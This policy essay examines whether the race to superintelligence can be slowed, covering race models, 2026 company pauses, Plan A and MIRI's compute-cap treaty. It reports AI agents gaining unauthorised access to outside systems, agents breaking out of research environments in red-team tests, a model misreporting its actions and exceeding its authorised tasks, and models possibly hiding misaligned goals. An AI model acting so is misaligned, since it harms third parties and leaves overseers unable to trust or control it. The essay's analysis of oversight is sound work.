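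Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see two further problems. If companies became very good at resisting hackers and spies, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left, and the arrangement would become much more dangerous. Sabotage also doesn't stop people from finding more efficient algorithms, so in time a country might be able to build superintelligence without a data centre large enough to attack. They conclude that threats could at best delay superintelligence, and are unsure whether the delay would be worth the danger.

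### How the race between companies differs

So far the players have been states, but companies build nearly all frontier AI. Their race is in some ways worse. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, however much harm it does to others. Suppose a catastrophe costs a company only 20, because it goes bankrupt, while it costs society 100. The company then gains by racing alone at any risk below 33%, although society would want it to stop at 9%. (The calculation treats a company as though it cared only about money, and its staff would presumably mind dying.)

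But the race between companies is also easier to control than the race between states. A government can make the same rules for every company in its territory, so that none loses customers to a domestic rival by being careful. No authority can do this for the United States and China. Losing is also less serious for a company, which does not have to fear conquest. It may lose its customers or its independence, but its staff can find other jobs, and a company that falls a year behind can sometimes catch up by copying the leader.

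The two races are connected, because companies use the contest between states as an argument against rules at home. OpenAI told the American government that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the country in its race with China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This is a serious argument if the race between states is real, but if it is not, the argument prevents governments from controlling the race between companies, which they could otherwise do.

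Companies clearly compete to build more capable models. The evidence of a race between states is more mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models for anyone to use. All of this would be unlikely if governments thought world domination was at stake. The United States has also repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In late 2025 it agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions.

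### What is China trying to do?

The case for racing also depends on what China wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has studied talk of an AI race for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered how such talk, or an actual race, could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support for the idea that China was racing to AGI, either in its public statements or in public evidence about its investment and how it concentrates its resources. The story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance, he wrote, was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think some people who tell this story believe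 it, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2017 the Chinese government set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, has said its goal is AGI. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used his announcement to argue that if the United States paused alone, China would gain an enormous advantage. But Wu runs a company, and American companies announced similar goals long before anyone in Washington spoke of a race to superintelligence.

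The Chinese government's own plans focus more on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan sets a target of over 70% penetration for AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. A country with these priorities may expect to benefit mainly from adopting AI widely, as countries did with electricity, and may not think that the first to build AGI will win everything.

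Public plans don't rule out a secret programme like the Soviet one for germ weapons, although the data centres needed for frontier AI would be harder to hide. And because American export controls limit China's supply of chips, it is hard to tell whether China is concentrating on adoption by choice or because it doesn't yet have enough chips to race.

A country with little interest in winning may still race if it fears losing. Suppose that China values victory at only 2 while the United States still values it at 10, that both would lose 10 by coming second, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the United States holds back, China does better by holding back too, because racing alone would score −3.1. But if the United States races, China scores −8.8 by racing and −14.5 by holding back, so it races. American officials who had expected a race would then probably think they had been right.

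The United States would score −5 in that race and 0 if both countries held back. It would therefore do better to hold back first, as long as China could see that the United States had done so and would quickly notice if it started racing again.

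## What has happened when AI developers tried to slow down?

In most models of an AI race, a developer that expects its rivals to continue has a strong reason to continue too. Since 2023 there have been several chances to see whether real developers behave this way. Outsiders have asked them to stop, companies have promised to stop under certain conditions, and in 2026 two leading companies stopped parts of their work.

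### The open letter of March 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

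No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have unintentionally met the letter's terms for a while. But Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter.

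Dario Amodei did not think a slowdown made much sense in 2023. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, his reason was that models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. A pause would have given researchers six months to study models that did not yet show the behaviour they were worried about. The signatories could reply that a pause is easier to arrange before much money is at stake.

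In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies preferred to say in advance what would make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and by August 2025 there were twelve. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

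Two of the leading companies have since made their promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

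Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Each clause makes sense for a single company, since stopping alone might not remove the danger, but problems arise when every company adopts the same rule. No company at the frontier now has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under a rule like Anthropic's. A rule like OpenAI's could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

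### The employees' statement of July 2026

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies (1,386) have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

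This request is much weaker than the one in the 2023 letter. The signatories asked for the ability to stop or pause later, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for either now. Some wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented in a personal capacity that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

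*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's official response that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Within weeks, the company was pausing some of its own training.

### The pauses of July and August

The immediate cause was a series of incidents, disclosed from July onwards, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, mostly during cybersecurity tests.

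OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then allowed each kind of work to resume once it had been secured. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks and seems to have ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

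Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI had slowed its work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level, but still released it on 3 September, after a 27-day slowdown. It added new safeguards and reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

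Research probably did not slow much during those weeks. OpenAI says the August pause did not halt all research, and Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. The new monitoring, in which AI systems watch other AI systems for signs of unauthorised behaviour, is a more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. However, if a company's computing power triples every year, it grows by 20% in two months.

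On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a report that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some training "for several weeks". If those weeks fell between its first disclosure on 30 July and the end of August, they must have included the day it said it did not need to pause.

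The two statements can both be true because Anthropic had paused only part of its model training. It had stopped using the riskier "environments", the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. It had also stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own such tests. By the end of August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments had not yet been reviewed.

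Anthropic had slowed down more in the spring, before any of the incidents became public. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Outsiders learned of this only in August or later, so a list of publicly announced pauses probably misses some slowdowns.

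### Amodei's essay and the replies

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the industry should slow improvements in capability whenever safeguards could not keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models behave as intended. He also warned that within six to 12 months, AI without sufficient safeguards might be able to direct swarms of agents that could take control of large parts of the internet.

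Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress. The third step was global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. For the second, Amodei wanted waivers from antitrust law, which can penalize rival companies for agreeing to hold back their products.

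The replies came within days:

- **Sam Altman** agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. He added the next day that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*
- **Elon Musk** wrote "Dario is right", and recirculated his own suggestion that competitors should review one another's models before release.
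- **Demis Hassabis**, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward". He had proposed in July that an industry standards body should test frontier models before release.
- **Mark Zuckerberg** implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

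The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. An obvious reason for suspicion is that companies at the front would keep their lead if everybody slowed down together. But this doesn't explain why they would also want outsiders with employee-like access to examine their work.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI promised only to let evaluators in, which does not by itself slow anything down. Neither committed to slower progress or a limit on computing power. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued in August that pacing meant giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that definition, the evaluators matter a good deal, because someone other than the developer has to judge whether the standards have been met.

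### OpenAI's second pause and the cancelled release

In September, a configuration error gave a research model at OpenAI limited access to the internet. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped its staff from using them for work that involved tools. It announced this on 25 September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports.

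OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws, and the company repaired those flaws and cut off internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs of the weaknesses they reported.

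OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought it was still holding back. The delay did no obvious harm, but it shows why a rival could not safely base its own pace on such announcements.

On 28 September, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Internal tests had found that the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor, and went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI kept the underlying model to train later versions of GPT-6 from it, according to Asianet Newsable's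 *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

Rivals released new models throughout:

| Company and period | What it stopped | For how long | What rivals released or announced meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), both during the wider slowdown |
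| OpenAI, to 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | The same two |
| Anthropic, around August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | The same two |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Sonnet 5.5 (28 September); Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September, limited access) |
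| OpenAI, from 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same day |

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its own pauses.

### What governments did

The American government has not tried to slow its AI companies down. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump told reporters on 26 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that the country led China by at least a year, and that people wanted to stop American progress because of that lead.

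Three days later Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of its measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The Washington summit produced two agreements with China. The governments will set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would have to share.

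Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

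This agreement covers one use of AI, and it could be worth having even if development never slowed. The two governments moved no closer on the pace of development. Trump used his speech at the same gathering to oppose any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction. So the United States is willing to slow AI development in China, though not at home, which suggests it believes AI can be slowed at least somewhat.

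### What the public wants

Opinion polls in the United States have consistently found more support for caution than for speed. All of these date from before the pauses of 2026:

| Poll | Date | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | July 2023 | 72% would slow AI development down | 8% would speed it up |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Spring 2025 | 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly | 9% would develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules |
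| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 5% support fast, unregulated development |

A poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found much the same as the polls by the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Those two institutes campaign for tighter control of AI, so their questions may be slanted, but the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, exists to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in technology. Its question is also the most useful of the three, because respondents were told that the rules might slow progress.

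None of the poll questions mentioned that slowing down might let China overtake the United States or delay a cancer treatment by some years, and support would probably fall if they did. People can also prefer caution without caring enough to vote on it. For now, though, the polls show that an American government trying to slow AI down would probably start with most voters on its side, so it is harder to blame the lack of action on public demand for faster progress.

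### Has any company given up its position?

The pauses count against the strongest version of the inevitability claim, that competition leaves a company no choice but to continue. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training while its competitors kept releasing models, though no law required it to stop. The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks did not prevent this.

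But they are weak evidence that a company would accept a real loss. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and Amodei's extra year or two would be about 15 to 30 times as long. OpenAI also came out of its summer slowdown with GPT-6 Astra, which used the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

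It is hard to tell whether OpenAI lost ground. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The programmer Simon Willison records these figures, along with several tests on which Astra did better. Four days later, Artificial Analysis revised its index, and Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied. A delay of a few weeks might have set OpenAI back by a few points or not at all.

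The pauses may even have helped OpenAI. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if the company had not paused. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers also risks lawsuits and angry customers. GPT-6.1 Astra misdescribed its own work, which would make it a worse product for anybody relying on it. Since OpenAI had self-interested reasons to hold back in each case, the pauses don't show that it would sacrifice its position for the public good.

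The clearest case of a leading developer making a sacrifice to slow down dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude that summer and decided not to release it, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude the following March. The decision probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, but it kept chatbots from the public for a few months at most, because a competitor had one ready.

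In 2026 the companies could fix the faults that had made them stop, or thought they could, and they resumed within weeks. None has yet faced a danger it did not know how to fix while a rival was about to overtake it. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI has said it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

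## Could governments enforce a slowdown, and what would it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause in 2026, and outsiders had no good way to check what they had stopped. To enforce a slowdown, governments would need to limit something they could find and count. Most proposals limit compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

Governments can control advanced chips more easily than the algorithms, data and skilled researchers that AI also depends on. People can copy algorithms and data almost for free, and researchers can change jobs, but few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia and Huawei are among the few designers of AI chips, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC are among the few manufacturers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The most advanced factories also need machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

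A developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and that many chips are hard to hide. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. If he is right, a government could enforce a slowdown without regulating laptops or small firms.

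### What to limit

Under one design, developers must stop at agreed capability checkpoints and may continue only if tests show that the model is safe enough. This targets the danger directly and leaves harmless models alone, but developers have to train a model before they can test it. Kokotajlo also worries that a capable model with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and hide them until nobody can stop it.

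Another design caps training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A regulator can apply the cap before training begins, without having to understand the model. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and nobody knows how much of it would produce a dangerous model.

A single country could adopt either design. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States start by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

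A treaty would extend the limits to other countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two later proposals are much more detailed.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell (2026). The group's announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. It tells the story of a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At its simplest it is an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts it. The main steps are:

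1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents, the American president proposes that the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it is behind and prefers a tie to losing.
2. Both countries declare where their chips are. They also send auditors to chip factories, to make sure that new chips go only to licensed data centres.
3. Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. Companies can still run existing models. *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan by an outside reader, suggests that inspectors would probably check only that nobody was training new ones.
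4. Training resumes in data centres that the other country can inspect. Companies have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing. They don't have to publish the trained parameters, and customers' conversations stay private.
5. The governments raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause development again.
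6. Huge numbers of these expert-level systems work on how to make superintelligence safe. In the story they succeed by 2040. If they did not, the pause could continue indefinitely.

In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the other countries monitor it, with no global regulator. Most major countries join within a year or two.

If one country thinks another is doing something dangerous, it starts with ordinary pressure such as tariffs. Its last resort is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can disable the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. The chips in those data centres might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or each side could build its new data centres in a third country near its rival. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada. Each could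 then seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

This threat may not be credible. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a government might therefore let its rival go ahead. Kokotajlo agreed that it might if the danger seemed moderate. He wants destroying data centres to be so damaging that a government would do it only to prevent something worse.

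A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This is a serious gap, because most disputes would be about ambiguous cases. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI to learn on the job. American experts might consider it reckless while Chinese regulators consider it safe, and Plan A leaves the two governments to argue about it.

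Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. He also thinks a world that followed it would still have about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a much longer halt. MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

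The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek had already used about four times the permitted compute to train its R1 model.

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could use them to train a forbidden model quickly.

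The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Capability, through a ceiling that governments raise together, and rapid self-improvement by AI | Training compute, large groups of unmonitored chips, and some research |
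| Who checks | Auditors from the other country, and anybody who reads the published research | A technical body, inspectors, and each country's intelligence agencies |
| What follows a breach | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of data centres built since the deal | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other steps to disrupt the project |
| How long it lasts | About ten years, or longer if safety research fails | Until the danger has passed, potentially decades |

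*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a weakness in the case for such a treaty. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but it spends much less effort arguing that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now.

Scher and colleagues argue for acting now because the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find and the less compute a dangerous model will need. They add that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control who runs it, which is more intrusive than controlling who trains one. These are good reasons to prepare early, but they justify an immediate halt only if dangerous AI is fairly close. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to their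 draft. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with measures to increase transparency and trust.

### What inspectors could check

Under either proposal, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were keeping to the rules and that no large undeclared ones existed. They could combine several methods:

| Method | What it can show | What works today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Makers and large customers have records, but governments would have to match them to actual chips |
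| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible wherever a government lets inspectors in |
| Power monitoring | How large a facility is and how heavily it is working | Possible for large sites, but reveals little about the purpose of the work |
| Workload monitoring | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Inspectors would need regular access to the chips, because automatic methods are unfinished |

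Workload monitoring is the hardest because inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing, but a company won't want a foreign inspector to see its customers' data or copy its model. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, then shift some of the inspectors' work to tamper-resistant devices as engineers develop them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Nobody has tested such a system between two rival powers. A list of further work, also titled *Plan A*, includes developing equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running models. Engineers have started on this equipment but haven't finished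 it. Ways to audit AI without exposing private information also need more work.

Governments would probably never find every chip. Plan A estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. Kokotajlo argues that critics who find this too optimistic should worry even more about having no agreement, because if a project with 1.5% of the chips could build superintelligence in two years, companies with nearly all of them could do it in months.

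His argument is convincing if progress depends mainly on compute, but weaker if a new algorithm could make large data centres unnecessary. In that case, Plan A might even help a secret project, because the project could use all the research that other companies had to publish.

### How quickly would a cap lose its effect?

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed cap gradually permits more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The time until a cap buys what 100 times as much compute once bought is ln 100 divided by the natural logarithm of that yearly factor:

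| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Time until the cap buys what 100 times the compute once bought |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |

If the computing power needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then after about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding MIRI's cap. Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one within about two and a half years, and would eventually cover home computers. This is why MIRI's researchers also want to restrict research, although they call that "controversial and normally a bad idea".

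These calculations assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as they do now. They probably wouldn't, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and many improvements show their full value only in large models. Investors would also have less reason to pay for research that nobody could use in a bigger model.

The equation that economists use for the production of ideas gives a rough sense of the difference. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. Suppose a cap stopped effort from growing at all. The time needed for a hundredfold gain then depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find:

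years = (100^β − 1) ÷ (β × ln 3)

The cap takes about eight years to lose a factor of 100 if β is 0.25, about 16 years if β is 0.5, and about 90 years if β is 1.

A cap on training alone would not freeze research effort, since researchers could still run many small experiments and AI could do more of the work. The true figure for such a cap is therefore likely between four years and these longer times. A sudden breakthrough could also disrupt any schedule. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of progress at once.

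Plan A deals with this by limiting progress in algorithms more tightly than the supply of chips. Governments can adjust its ceiling on capability as algorithms improve, so the ceiling doesn't become less effective the way a fixed limit on computing operations does. But to enforce the ceiling, someone has to judge how capable each new model is, which is harder than counting chips.

### Would less careful developers take the lead?

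If only the most careful developers slow down, others may overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. So a pause by one country would gain little time, and even an agreement between two would eventually have to include everyone else.

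Kokotajlo replies that slowing the American industry would also slow its Chinese rivals, because they copy many of its ideas and train their models on the outputs of American models. This makes it less likely that China would get far ahead, but China could still draw level, since catching up is usually easier than leading. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would progress with nothing to copy.

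Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. So a six-month pause by the leading companies alone would give open-weight developers time to catch up. A cap on all developers would stop them too, but people could still use models they had already downloaded.

American export controls are the best evidence so far on whether governments can restrict compute. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The limits seem to matter, since DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's main problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained competitive models using weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers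 brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024.

These results don't show that an agreed cap would fail. The United States has changed its controls repeatedly, and China gains nothing by helping to enforce them. Under a joint agreement, both governments would have a reason to find missing chips. But Kokotajlo thinks the smuggling has made such an agreement harder to reach, because if China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove to the United States that it isn't hiding them. He wants the United States to either enforce its controls properly or repeal them.

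### What would people lose by waiting?

Many people on both sides have a stake in the answer. Nvidia loses sales when governments restrict chips. Séb Krier, who has worked on policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects his description of the plan. MIRI and the AI Futures Project don't sell AI, but they depend on donors who take its dangers seriously. Alexander wrote parts of Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment.

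The most obvious drawback of waiting is that people would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, as Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance. Kokotajlo, by contrast, compares even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

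Bostrom considers what would happen if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People might then live for about 1,400 years on average, compared with the 40 or so they have left today. If the only choice were to build it now or never, people alive today could expect to live longer with it unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

A slowdown only changes when superintelligence is built, however, so its value depends on how much safer superintelligence would be after the delay. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so roughly 8% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay and lose their chance of a much longer life. Suppose that superintelligence built now would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The average person alive today would then have an 80% chance of benefiting. After a ten-year delay, 92% of today's people would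 still be alive, so waiting would improve that average chance if it cut the risk to below about 13%.

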